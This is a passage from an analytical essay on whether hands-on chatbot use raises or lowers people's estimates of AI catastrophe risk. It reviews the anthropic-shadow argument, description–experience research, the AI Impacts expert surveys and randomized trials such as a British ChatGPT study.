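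The error grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the past is no guide to the probability of a disaster that nobody could survive. They mention AI as a possible cause of extinction, but they mainly discuss dangers such as asteroids, whose frequency scientists estimate partly from craters. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. The argument is relevant to AI mostly because a chatbot user may treat 500 quiet sessions as such a record.

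Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the conclusion is wrong. Survivors do tend to find fewer eruptions in their past than the true rate would suggest, but their survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare. According to Thomas, these two effects cancel out. If Q is known, the probability of having k eruptions in n periods and surviving all of them is

C(n, k) × P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

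To compare two possible values of P, we calculate this probability for each and divide one by the other. The last factor, Q^k, is the same for both, so it cancels. The remaining calculation is the one we would make for a coin that landed heads k times in n flips. With a long enough record, the observed frequency is therefore a good estimate of the true one, even though nobody could have observed a fatal eruption.

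Thomas argues that humanity's survival is informative, and explains why the opposite view is tempting by comparing two groups of people on a Mediterranean diet. A researcher who seeks out ten 100-year-olds on the diet learns little about it from the fact that none of them has died of a heart attack, because people who had would not be in the group. A researcher who picked ten young people on the diet at random, and later found that all ten had reached 100, would have strong evidence in its favour. Thomas likens humanity's survival to that of the second group.

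I find no flaw in this calculation that would rescue the stronger claim, but its consequences for AI are modest.

If each session carried a 1% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving 500 sessions would be only 0.7%, so survival is strong evidence against a risk that high. But few people who worry about AI think that today's chatbots could end the world in any given session. Thomas notes that we have little evidence about new kinds of catastrophe from technology that does not exist yet. Survival so far is much weaker evidence about systems that nobody has built than about dangers that could already have killed us.

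People could learn from an AI disaster that left survivors, as South Korea seems to have learned from MERS, and their reactions might then look more like those in the experiments.

### Contested arguments

A participant in an experiment who reads that an option carries a 10% chance of losing 32 points has no reason to doubt the figure. De Palma and colleagues point out that researchers have almost always compared sampling with odds stated this precisely. When the odds are unclear, people must first judge how likely the event is, then decide how much it should matter.

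Suppose the author of an essay puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. A reader thinks there is one chance in five that this is right, and would otherwise put the chance at 0.1%. The reader's own estimate is then

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.1% ≈ 2.1%

The 1992 formula for losses turns this into a decision weight of about 6.4%. The reader gives the catastrophe three times the weight their own estimate warrants, but less than the author's estimate would. A reader who trusted the essay even less might give it almost no weight, and quiet sessions could then lower that weight very little.

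Other findings suggest that when people believe a description, it could influence them more than the formula implies. De Palma and colleagues cite evidence that people's weights depart further from the true probabilities when the outcome is emotional, such as an electric shock, than when it is money. People also judge gambles less optimistically when the stakes are high.

Descriptions of AI risk also do not all agree. Hertwig and Wulff mention parents who follow a website's recommendations to pages attacking vaccines, and so read something very different from a balanced table of benefits and harms. People who read about AI for years will probably meet both alarming and dismissive arguments. If their estimates hardly change, the arguments may have offset each other, so the small change would not show that reading has less influence than experience.

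### Estimates that are not small

The prediction works best for events that people consider rare, but at least half of the audience at the Harvard event put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 40% or more. Someone who puts the chance at 50% has no rare event to underweight, and someone who puts it at 95% considers a good outcome the rare event.

However, these figures are not directly comparable with the probabilities in the experiments. A 10% chance in a gamble applies to one draw, while a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe usually covers decades or longer. Spread evenly over 20 years, a 10% chance is about 1 in 69,000 per day, and a 50% chance is about 1 in 10,500. Measured per day, even a pessimist believes the event is rare, so the prediction might still apply.

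Rescuing the analogy this way has two problems. First, most people who give high estimates expect the danger to come from future systems, so they do not think it is spread evenly over time. Second, the daily probabilities are far smaller than those in the experiments. Even the study of early and late warnings used a loss with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

### Simulated experience

Hertwig and Wulff list studies that found differences between description and experience outside gambles, in medical judgments, consumer choices, games of strategy, causal reasoning and even visual search. These findings support the analogy because they make it less likely that the gap appears only when people press buttons for small payments. But Hertwig and Wulff add that not all of these differences involve overweighting or underweighting rare events, and the prediction about chatbots depends on that kind of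 misweighting.

Research on investing provides a better reply, because it tested whether simulated experience can teach people about a risk they would otherwise only read about. In 2013, Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley studied a "risk tool" that lets people divide money between a safe deposit and a stock, then watch simulated results build up in a chart. People who used it judged the stock's risk more accurately, felt better informed and invested more in it than people who read descriptions. Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2015), in *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience*, also found that people understood an investment better after drawing random results from a distribution they had already read about. Because they had already read the description, new facts about the investment can't explain that benefit.

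Later results are less encouraging. Lejarraga, Ranganathan and Wulff (2024), in *Can simulated experience be harnessed to help people make investment decisions?*, tried to reproduce the 2013 findings in four online studies with 3,804 people. In the first study, people put 53% of their money into the stock after using the risk tool, 51% after reading a description and 52% with no help. The tool also didn't change how risky people thought the stock was.

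Their second study included a risk closer to a catastrophe, a 2% chance in each period that the stock would crash and wipe out about 70% of the investment. This made the stock worse on average than the deposit. About two-thirds of people who invested for 20 periods would never see a crash. Among participants who had already invested for 20 periods, those who then read a description put 40% of their money into the stock, while those who then sampled individual results put in 54%.

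Lejarraga and colleagues conclude overall that none of the tools changed how much risk people took. But this difference is fairly large and in the direction expected from research on gambles. The difference may have a simpler cause than the weight people gave to the crash, because those who read the description learned that £100 would grow to an average of £115.43 in the stock and £117.91 in the deposit.

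The effects of simulation may also be short-lived. In *How Persistent are the Effects of Experience Sampling on Investor Behavior?*, Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2017) found that simulations changed how people saw the risk in the short term but not how they invested over longer periods.

Even a tool that worked well for investments would be hard to copy for AI, because a simulation needs a known distribution to draw from. Lejarraga and colleagues could base the stock's ordinary returns on a US share index from 1973 to 2008. They had to choose the probability of the crash themselves, which was fine for an experiment because the crash then happened at that rate. Someone simulating AI catastrophe would also have to choose the probability, but couldn't know whether it was right. If the programmer made a catastrophe happen in one run out of ten, users would learn roughly that rate. This might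 help them grasp what a 10% risk means, but it would give them no reason to believe the true risk is 10% rather than 1% or 50%.

Hertwig and Wulff acknowledge that research on the gap is "mute" where neither description nor experience exists. Taken strictly, this limit covers AI catastrophe, even for someone who has read essays on AI risk and used a chatbot, because the essays do not establish a probability and using a chatbot is not experience of a catastrophe. People have to rely on analogy, for example by asking whether future systems will be more like today's chatbots or like nothing they have used.

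The research applies much better to smaller harms that users can experience directly. Suppose a chatbot makes a serious factual error in 1 answer out of 200. Researchers could measure and publish that rate, and users could also discover it through experience. After 100 answers, about 61% of users would not have seen such an error, and the gap predicts that these users would check the next answer less carefully than someone who had just read the error rate.

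## How hands-on use could still raise an estimate

Someone who uses a chatbot long enough to learn how often it makes mistakes also learns what it can do. That knowledge could raise their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe even if every session goes well, because a chatbot that is more capable than they expected is evidence that much more capable systems may be coming. People may also give extra weight to evidence they gathered themselves. Neither effect depends on the description–experience gap.

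### Evidence of capability

If only AI far more capable than today's chatbots could cause a catastrophe, the risk is the product of two probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(developers build very capable AI) × P(catastrophe if they do)

The second probability is the conditional risk. Suppose Clara, an invented user, thinks there is a 20% chance that developers will build very capable AI by 2050, and a 10% chance that it will cause a catastrophe if they do, so she puts the total risk at 2%. If an evening with a chatbot persuades her that the chance of very capable AI is 60%, the total rises to 6%, even though she has heard no new argument that such AI would be dangerous.

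One evening can justify a change this large if Clara sees something she had thought unlikely. Say she has drafted a contract with a subtle mistake in it, and gives a chatbot only a 20% chance of being able to find the mistake. If it can, she will put the chance of very capable AI by 2050 at 60%, and if it can't, at 10%. Before she tries, her overall figure is

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%

Her total risk rises to 6% if the chatbot finds the mistake and falls to 1% if it doesn't. So capability evidence raises people's estimates when their chatbot does better than they expected and lowers them when it does worse. Yoshua Bengio's first sessions with ChatGPT reassured him because he looked for failures and found them.

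The possible rise also depends on what someone believed beforehand. A person who thinks very capable AI is 90% likely, with the same conditional risk of 10%, has a total risk estimate of 9%, and becoming certain that such AI is coming would raise it only to 10%. Someone who thinks very capable AI would be perfectly safe has a total of zero, however impressive the chatbot is. Bengio knew the argument for danger but thought human-level AI was far off, so his estimate could rise a lot.

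Asking whether the essay or the chatbot had the larger effect can be misleading, because the two probabilities multiply. Suppose Clara starts with a conditional risk of only 1%, so that her total is 0.2%. An essay raises the conditional risk to 10%, and later a chatbot raises the chance of very capable AI from 20% to 60%. The essay adds 1.8 percentage points to her total and the chatbot adds 4. If she had used the chatbot first, it would have added 0.4 points and the essay 5.4. In this example, whichever comes second seems to have the larger effect. Someone who spent years reading about AI risk and then became alarmed during one evening with a chatbot might credit the chatbot with a change that the reading had made possible.

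Use may also change the conditional risk. If Clara comes to think that very capable AI has a 60% chance of arriving but only a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, her total is 1.8%, slightly lower than when she started. A chatbot that usually understands what she means might lower her conditional risk in this way. During the discussion that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* studied, the moderator asked whether language models might be better able to interpret human goals because they learn from human data. But the conditional risk could also rise, for instance if Clara concludes that there is less time to make such systems safe. If it rose to 15%, her total would be 9%.

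### What happened to researchers' estimates

The 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers provide a rough test of whether evidence of capability raises estimates of the risk of catastrophe. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran both surveys. The questionnaire for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* dates from August 2022 or earlier, and the group asked researchers nearly identical questions in 2023.

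| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year by which there is a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |
| Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment (median) | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that inability to control AI causes it (median) | 10% | 10% |
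| Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, assuming machines can do every task better (mean) | 14% | 9% |

The date in the first row moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in about 14 months. If researchers had multiplied the two probabilities and kept the conditional risk fixed, one might expect their estimates of extinction to have risen too, but neither median rose. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the mean answer to the broader extinction question is roughly −3 to +4 points, which rules out a tripling like Clara's.

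One likely reason is that these extinction questions had no deadline. A researcher who was already sure that human-level AI would arrive eventually could hardly raise that probability. Moving the expected arrival from 2060 to 2047 makes a catastrophe by 2050 more likely, but need not change the chance that one ever happens. In 2023 AI Impacts added a version of the question with a 100-year limit, but there is no 2022 version to compare it with.

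The conditional risk may also have fallen. The last question in the table measures something close to it, because respondents had to assume that the machines would exist and then divide 100% among several long-run outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the mean chance given to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and that the share of researchers giving it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, though the median did not change. If the conditional risk fell as much as the mean did, the chance of very capable AI would have to rise by more than half to keep the total risk the same.

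It is also unclear whether researchers multiply the probability of human-level AI by the risk it would pose. In 2023 their mean estimate of extinction or similar disempowerment was 16.2%, well above the 9% they gave to extremely bad outcomes if human-level AI exists. The overall risk can't be higher than the conditional risk unless less capable AI could also cause the catastrophe. The question format may explain some of the difference, since people who have to divide 100% among several outcomes may give less to the extreme ones. But researchers who start to expect human-level AI sooner may also never revise their overall risk estimate.

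Some researchers object to the survey questions themselves. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, complains that some questions assume developers will build machines that outperform people at every task. Someone who gives such machines a 20% chance, and puts the risk at 5% if they are built, faces a total of only 1%. The assumption matters less for the well-known 5% median, which comes from a question without it. Tim van Erven, who took the survey and regretted it, points out that the scenarios did not make clear how capable the AI would be or when it would arrive. Respondents may have had quite different systems in mind.

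The dates are also uncertain. In 2023, researchers put human-level AI 17 years away when asked for the year in which it would have a 50% chance of existing, but 34 years away when asked how likely it was by given years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that even the combined forecast depends on judgement calls about how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to merge the curves. Still, both figures are below the 2022 combined forecast of 37 years, so the move towards earlier dates is probably real. Forecasts for 32 narrower tasks moved much less, by an average of one year, and 11 of them moved later.

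This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of hands-on use. Between the two surveys, companies released GPT-4, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Two open letters about AI safety drew wide publicity, and governments began to discuss regulation. A researcher could have changed a forecast after using GPT-4, reading its test results or talking to worried colleagues. The surveys compared researchers in different years rather than users with non-users, and few AI researchers can have avoided chatbots altogether by late 2023. Researchers would need a randomized experiment to separate these causes.

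Comparisons within the 2023 survey have similar problems. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the rest, and according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* they also gave a higher median probability of extinction. This fits the idea that people who expect capable AI sooner see more risk, but the groups differ in many other ways. The *FAQ* also reports a median of 5% among researchers who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so a 5% estimate does not seem to require years of reading.

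Newer surveys do not yet extend the comparison. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its 2025 FAQ still described the results as "coming soon". In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* survey asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62%. This figure can't be compared with the earlier medians because the harm is far smaller than extinction.

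Researchers may have become more willing to slow AI down, but that doesn't necessarily mean their estimates of the risk have changed. In 2023, about 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ too much for the results to show how far opinion moved.

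### The weight of one's own evidence

Using a chatbot might also persuade someone more than reading an essay containing the same facts, because they found the facts out for themselves. This is hard to test, since people who experience something usually learn more about it than people who hear about it. Simonsohn, Karlsson and colleagues (2008), in *The tree of experience in the forest of information*, avoided this problem by using games in which everyone saw all the results but helped produce only some of them.

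In the first experiment, 72 students in Gothenburg played in sessions of 12, divided into three groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every student picked a number from 1 to 7. If all four members of a group picked 7, each earned 130 Swedish crowns, but a student who picked 7 when someone else in the group picked 1 earned only 10. Picking 1 guaranteed 70. The best choice therefore depended on the lowest number the other three would pick. After each round, the screen showed all 12 choices and the computer randomly assigned everyone to new groups.

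Because of the shuffling, a student's own group was no better a guide to the next round than the other two groups. Yet students behaved as if the choices in their own group counted about twice as much. Suppose 10 of the 11 other players picked 7 and one picked 1. The chance of being with the low player next time is 3 in 11, or 27%. A student who counts each member of their own group twice will act as if the chance were about 40% after playing with the low player, but 21% after only seeing that player's choice on the screen.

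The mistake cost students money. They earned an average of 73 crowns, and Simonsohn and colleagues calculate that a student who weighted all the choices equally would have averaged about 82. The extra weight did not shrink with practice.

To check whether the students had just paid less attention to the other groups, the researchers ran two more experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players can cooperate or gain at the other's expense. In one, 54 people at MIT changed partners at random after each round and saw what every pair had done. Only their last partner's choice had a detectable effect on what they did next. Among people who had just cooperated, 86% did so again if their partner had cooperated too, compared with 64% if the partner had not. But when asked at the end, the participants recalled how often the whole group had cooperated almost as accurately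 as they recalled their own partners' choices. In the other experiment, people wrote down every player's choice after each round, and still only their own partner's choice had a detectable effect.

This is good evidence that experience can influence behaviour more than equally useful information from watching, but weaker evidence about beliefs. Someone whose partner has just cheated them may stop cooperating out of anger, even though they know that most people in the room cooperate. Simonsohn and colleagues suspect that emotion explains the effect. *The Weight of Personal Experience* (Miller and Maniadis, 2012) also found that events people experienced had more influence than equally informative events they observed, but it too measured behaviour.

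Conlon and colleagues came closer to measuring beliefs in their 2022 paper *Not Learning from Others*. They paid people for accurate guesses about the mix of coloured balls in an urn. Participants drew some balls themselves, and a partner drew others. They adjusted their guesses much less in response to the partner's draws than to their own, even when the experimenter passed on the results exactly or they watched the partner draw. The researchers concluded that distrust, confusion and poor memory could not explain this. If the result carries over to AI, reading the transcript of someone else's chatbot session should change an estimate less than having the same session oneself.

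Personal history also seems to affect beliefs over much longer periods. Malmendier and Nagel's *Depression Babies* (2011), which used surveys of American households from 1960 to 2007, found that people who had lived through years of poor stock returns were less likely to own stocks and expected lower future returns. They could have looked up the returns from before they were born, but the years they had lived through influenced them more, especially the recent ones. An economic crisis usually affects people much more than a chatbot session does, though, because they can lose their jobs and savings.

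Taking part does not always teach people more than watching. Simonsohn and colleagues describe a study in which people who had watched others attempt a task then did better at it than those who had practised. In another, people who watched someone receive electric shocks after a signal learned to fear the signal, and their reactions did not differ significantly from those of people who had received the shocks. But they also note that workers at other companies hardly changed how much of their employer's stock they held after Enron collapsed. The collapse seems to have made little impression on them, even though it was widely reported.

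### When the extra weight is justified

Giving more weight to one's own evidence is reasonable when an author might be wrong or have a motive to exaggerate. Hertwig and Wulff point out that every description has an author and leaves things out. Suppose Clara reads that a chatbot found a subtle mistake in a contract. She thinks the writer would be twice as likely to report this if chatbots could do it than if they couldn't. Her belief that they can should then rise from 20% to 33%, which raises her estimate of the chance of very capable AI to about 27% and of total risk to 2.7%. Seeing the chatbot do it would raise the total to 6%. Both changes are correct, although seeing it raises her estimate of total risk six times as much as reading about it.

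A user can also choose the test. If Clara wrote the contract herself, she knows that nobody picked the example from hundreds of failed attempts and that the chatbot did not learn the answer from a published copy. Other facts are hard to convey in writing, such as how well a chatbot responds when a user keeps changing the question. This is only a limited reason to raise an estimate, though, because chatbots mostly produce text, which a transcript can reproduce exactly.

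The extra weight is harder to defend when the user could have read the same fact in a source they trust. If Clara had read careful tests and was already 95% sure that chatbots could find such mistakes, she would have put the chance of very capable AI at 57.5% before the session, and watching it happen should add only 2.5 points. If she had read nothing and counted her own observation twice, as the students in Gothenburg seemed to do, her estimate would go from 20% to 90% instead of 60%, and her estimate of total risk would go to 9%.

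A large jump after a session may still end at the right estimate. Suppose Clara read those tests a year ago, believed them, and never got round to changing her estimate from 20%. When the chatbot finds her mistake and she moves to 60%, the new estimate is sensible, and her error was not moving sooner. Shlomi describes an experiment by Newell and Rakow that shows how this can happen. They told people that a fair die had four black faces and two white ones, and asked them to predict each roll. The best strategy is to predict black every time. People who saw the result after each prediction chose black more often than people who didn't, although the results gave them no new information about the die.

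Giving personal experience extra weight makes a change in an estimate larger, but no more likely to be a rise. In the earlier example, 500 quiet sessions justified lowering the estimated chance of catastrophe from 10% to about 8%. A user who counted each session twice would lower it to 6.3%. Someone who trusts their own experience too much could end up too worried or too calm, depending on whether the chatbot's abilities or its good behaviour made the stronger impression.

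## Trials of hands-on chatbot use

Researchers can test which impression is stronger by having some people use a chatbot and comparing their views with those of people who didn't. Three teams ran randomized trials of this kind between April and July 2023, when chatbots were still new to many people. In the largest trial, using ChatGPT made people less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity. The two smaller trials showed no sign of the opposite effect.

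### Short conversations

One conversation with a chatbot seems to change how people feel about that chatbot more than how they feel about AI in general. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from April 2023 with 220 people. Some had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and the rest had none. The researchers measured how much people feared and enjoyed the chatbot, how human it seemed, and how they felt about AI in medicine, recruitment and government.

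People who had the conversation were less afraid of the chatbot and enjoyed it more, but they also took a more critical and realistic view of its abilities. They were less afraid of AI in familiar uses such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative areas. Their hopes for what AI could do for society stayed the same.

An AI catastrophe is a highly speculative danger, so these results suggest that one conversation won't change people's views of it much. However, the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. If the two groups were equal in size, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.38 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 65th percentile, and it could easily have missed a much smaller one.

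The more critical view of the chatbot's abilities may also have reassured people, as Yoshua Bengio's first sessions with ChatGPT reassured him.

In June 2023, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano asked questions closer to the subject of catastrophe for their paper *P(doom) versus AI optimism*. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, they recruited 402 US residents online and randomly divided them into two groups. One group talked to ChatGPT or to one of two companion chatbots, Replika and Anima, for at least ten minutes before taking a survey. The other group went straight to the survey. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will destroy or take over the world, but the survey measured agreement with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Most people disagreed with them.

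The paper's abstract mentions a test of brief exposure but does not give the result. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper by the consultancy OwnYourAI, reports that chatting made no significant difference to people's attitudes, except that those who had just chatted were less interested in talking to another chatbot. It also gives average agreement with the statements about doom as 3.4 on a seven-point scale, a little below the neutral point of 4. A secondhand summary from a company that sells AI services is weak evidence, so this trial should count for less than the others.

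Even a firm finding of no effect would be hard to interpret, because the trial combined different kinds of chatbot. Ten minutes of friendly conversation with Replika shows a person very little of what AI can do at work. If people had become more worried after using ChatGPT and less worried after using the companion chatbots, the overall average might not have changed.

### Half an hour of work with ChatGPT

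The clearest result comes from a British study, *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024). In July 2023, the researchers worked with the polling company YouGov to recruit 1,041 working-age adults who already had ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged 504 randomly chosen participants to use ChatGPT for three work tasks and told the other 537 to do the same tasks without it.

Participants had to improve a harsh, error-filled email about a dispute at work, judge how persuasive two texts about universal basic income were, and answer three questions adapted from a law school admission test. The whole survey took the typical participant 28 minutes. The researchers paid twice YouGov's normal rate, plus a bonus for the best 10% of each group, so people had a reason to take the tasks seriously.

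Afterwards, everyone answered the same questions about their job and about AI on five-point scales. The researchers converted each answer to a yes or no for whether the person agreed with the statement or thought the event likely. The intervals below are based on the study's standard errors.

| Statement | Agreed without ChatGPT | Change with ChatGPT (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
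| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | −10.2 | −16.3 to −4.1 |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | −8.3 | −14.2 to −2.4 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | +7.5 | +1.4 to +13.6 |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | +8.8 | +3.1 to +14.5 |
| Software, AI or a robot will replace my job within five years | 19.1% | −2.7 | −7.4 to +2.0 |
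| I will lose my job within five years because others are better with technology | 9.2% | +0.2 | −3.3 to +3.7 |

Using ChatGPT reduced the share who saw AI as a serious threat to humanity from 48.8% to 38.6%. If it had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about once in 1,000 trials, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with six comparisons in the table. Before the experiment, Haslberger and colleagues had registered the opposite hypothesis, that people who used generative AI would express more negative attitudes towards it.

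These figures come from a manuscript dated July 2024. The abstract of the journal version, *Rage against the machine?* (2025), reports the same sample size and again no increase in people's sense of risk to their jobs, but it no longer mentions more positive attitudes to AI. This may only be a change of emphasis, since the article is mainly about social policy.

In this trial, support for government limits on AI fell along with perceived threat. The fall in support is at least as relevant as the fall in perceived threat, because the description–experience gap concerns choices. A survey answer about limits has little consequence for the respondent, but it is closer to a consequential choice than an opinion about the size of the threat is.

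### Why ChatGPT might have calmed people

This result fits the prediction that ordinary use makes people less concerned, but the absence of a catastrophe is a poor explanation for it. With the invented numbers used earlier, one uneventful session should lower an estimate of 10% by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Most of these people had also used ChatGPT before, so they could hardly have learned much about AI safety from another uneventful half hour.

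The people who used ChatGPT may simply have liked it, since the great majority rated it as useful or very useful. A pleasant experience with a technology can make it seem better in every respect, even those the experience did not test. The group's greater optimism about benefiting from AI fits this explanation.

People may also have noticed what ChatGPT could not do. At the end of the survey, participants wrote a few sentences about what matters most in dealing with AI's effects on jobs. Before analysing these answers, the researchers removed 38 that ChatGPT had probably written, 37 of them from the group that used it for the tasks. In the remaining answers, that group gave 1.4 percentage points more space to AI's limitations and 1.3 points less to the need to help people who lose their jobs. These differences are small, and the two groups' answers had about the same overall tone, so disappointment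 with ChatGPT probably explains little of the ten-point fall.

Another possibility is that the comparison group became more negative. They had to do fairly demanding tasks without ChatGPT, which they all had access to, and they knew the study was about generative AI. Some may have resented the restriction, or spent the half hour thinking about how easily ChatGPT could have done the work. The researchers pre-tested another group whose instructions didn't mention AI, but left it out of the final experiment because these participants gave worse answers and many used ChatGPT anyway.

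We also don't know how long the effect lasted, because participants answered the questions in the same sitting as the tasks. Another result suggests that some of their answers were temporary. People who had used ChatGPT placed themselves about a third of a point further left on an 11-point political scale. Haslberger and colleagues doubt that the tasks changed anyone's basic political commitments, and suggest that people who had just expressed support for left-wing policies described themselves as more left-wing to be consistent. The answers about AI could be temporary too, although participants gave them before the political questions.

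### People who had already used ChatGPT

The trial measures the effect of additional use, since everyone in the comparison group also had a ChatGPT account. About 30% of the sample used ChatGPT at least once a week, and 23% said they never used it. Haslberger and colleagues argue that this prior use makes their estimates conservative, because any "wow" effect should be weaker among people who already know roughly what ChatGPT can do.

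That argument depends on the first encounter changing attitudes in the same direction as later use, but more strongly. A first encounter could instead alarm people and later ones reassure them. If so, many participants would have been alarmed months before the trial, and the researchers would have seen only the reassurance. The results were similar when the researchers excluded frequent users, which is some evidence against this possibility. But many of the remaining participants had used ChatGPT occasionally, so an experiment with people who had never used a chatbot would be a much better test.

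Most participants were probably also using an old model. In YouGov's initial poll, 84% of people with ChatGPT accounts had free ones, which at that time gave access to GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4. The stories that prompted the question, such as Bengio's, are about people who tried a model and were surprised by how capable it was. An extra session with GPT-3.5, eight months after it appeared in ChatGPT, was unlikely to surprise people in the same way.

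### Agreement and probability

The Harvard study of a public event collected people's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, but none of these three trials seems to have done so. We can't convert a ten-point fall in agreement into a change in stated probability, because people can agree or disagree with the same statement for very different reasons.

Two people who both put the chance of human extinction at 5% could reasonably answer the British question differently, because one considers that chance high enough to be a serious threat and the other doesn't. A user whose estimate falls from 30% to 10% might agree both times, while someone near the borderline might change their answer without changing their estimate. "A serious threat to humanity" could also mean mass unemployment or widespread false information, and a pleasant half hour with ChatGPT might make people less worried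 about those without affecting their views on extinction.

Agreement scales are still useful because many people find it hard to put a number on something they have never thought about, and the numbers they give are very sensitive to wording. The best design would ask people for both their agreement and their probability estimates. If agreement fell while stated probabilities stayed the same, that would suggest people had come to feel better about AI without changing their forecast.

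### Changes that an average can hide

The stories about chatbots changing people's minds do not require most users to become alarmed. Suppose 100 people who each put the chance of catastrophe at 5% spend an evening with a chatbot. Afterwards, 95 of them lower their estimates to 4%, and the other five raise theirs to 50%. The median falls to 4%, but the mean rises to

0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 50% = 6.3%

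A newspaper could truthfully report that the typical user became calmer, and five people would have good stories about the evening that changed their minds.

The British results are consistent with a minority like this. Among the 504 people encouraged to use ChatGPT, about 51 fewer agreed that AI was a serious threat than we would expect from the comparison group's answers. It could be that 51 people stopped agreeing and nobody started, but it could equally be that 76 stopped and 25 started, in which case using ChatGPT alarmed about one person in 20. The researchers asked each person only after the tasks, so we can't tell these cases apart.

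In the trial, using ChatGPT made almost no difference to the overall share of people who expected to lose their jobs because others were better with technology, but the overall figure hid opposite changes among women and men. The share fell from 13% to 7% among women and rose from 8% to 10% among men. It also rose among people without degrees and fell slightly among graduates. The researchers compared several groups on several questions, so these differences could be due to chance. The fall in perceived threat to humanity, by contrast, was about the same for men and women.

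To find large individual changes, researchers would need to survey both chatbot users and a comparison group before and after the trial, because some people's answers change from day to day for no particular reason. If large increases were more common among users, chatbots would be changing some people's minds even if the average barely moved.

### An algorithm as the boss

A field experiment in February 2023 compared experience of AI with reading about it, using workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Researchers first asked American workers whether they supported using algorithms in place of people to make various public policy decisions. They then offered some workers a better task for $3 and others a less attractive one for $1. Some workers learned that an algorithm had decided which task they got, and others that a person had.

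The workers classified experts' comments. Each worker was randomly assigned comments that were optimistic about AI, pessimistic about AI, or about the fashion industry. Several days later, what appeared to be a different employer surveyed the workers again. More than 1,500 people took part.

Working for an algorithmic boss affected the quality of people's work, the time they spent on it and their willingness to do more. The researchers found no evidence that it affected people's support for using AI in public policy. The comments affected that support, even among people whose earlier views they contradicted, and the effect was still there days later.

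This result fits poorly with the claim that experience changes people's views of AI more than text does. The delay of several days and the apparently unrelated employer also make it less likely than in the British experiment that workers were reporting a passing mood or saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

Still, the workers learned only that an algorithm had made one decision about them, which told them almost nothing about what AI can do, whereas the comments were about the subject of the survey. Using a chatbot for an hour would give people much more to think about. The experiment does show that people can react to an AI system in their own lives without drawing any conclusion about AI in general, as Schmidt and colleagues also found with their chatbot.

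### Longer use and newer models

Use over several days has not produced clear changes in general attitudes either. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, a 2026 experiment, 52 people had friendly conversations with a chatbot for five days and, at another time, kept a journal instead. Their average attitude to AI chatbots was 3.37 after the conversations and 3.40 after the journaling. The data were about six times as probable if the conversations had no effect as under the alternative tested (a Bayes factor of about 6). This is decent evidence that a few days of chat do little to change people's general view of chatbots, but the experiment did not measure beliefs about AI catastrophe.

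*Attitudes towards AI counseling*, a 2025 study from Hong Kong, used a counselling chatbot based on GPT-4. Half of its 110 participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the other half believed they were talking to a person. Among those who knew, the average score for negative attitudes to AI rose from 3.00 to 3.09, and the average score for positive attitudes fell from 3.50 to 3.48. Neither change was significant. The study had no comparison group of people who didn't talk to the chatbot.

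Researchers have run longer trials to study loneliness and relationships. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week experiment that included 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. Researchers could add a weekly question to a trial like Guingrich and Graziano's to test whether people's concern about AI catastrophe falls as uneventful sessions accumulate.

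The bigger omission is that nobody seems to have published a randomized trial in which people used one of the strongest models of 2025 or 2026, or an AI agent that carries out long tasks by itself, and then gave their views on catastrophic risk. Results from GPT-3.5 are a poor guide to what such a trial would find. People who ask a chatbot to tidy up an email get useful help and probably notice a few mistakes. They would learn something quite different about where the technology is going if they gave an agent a week's work and got it back finished a few hours later.

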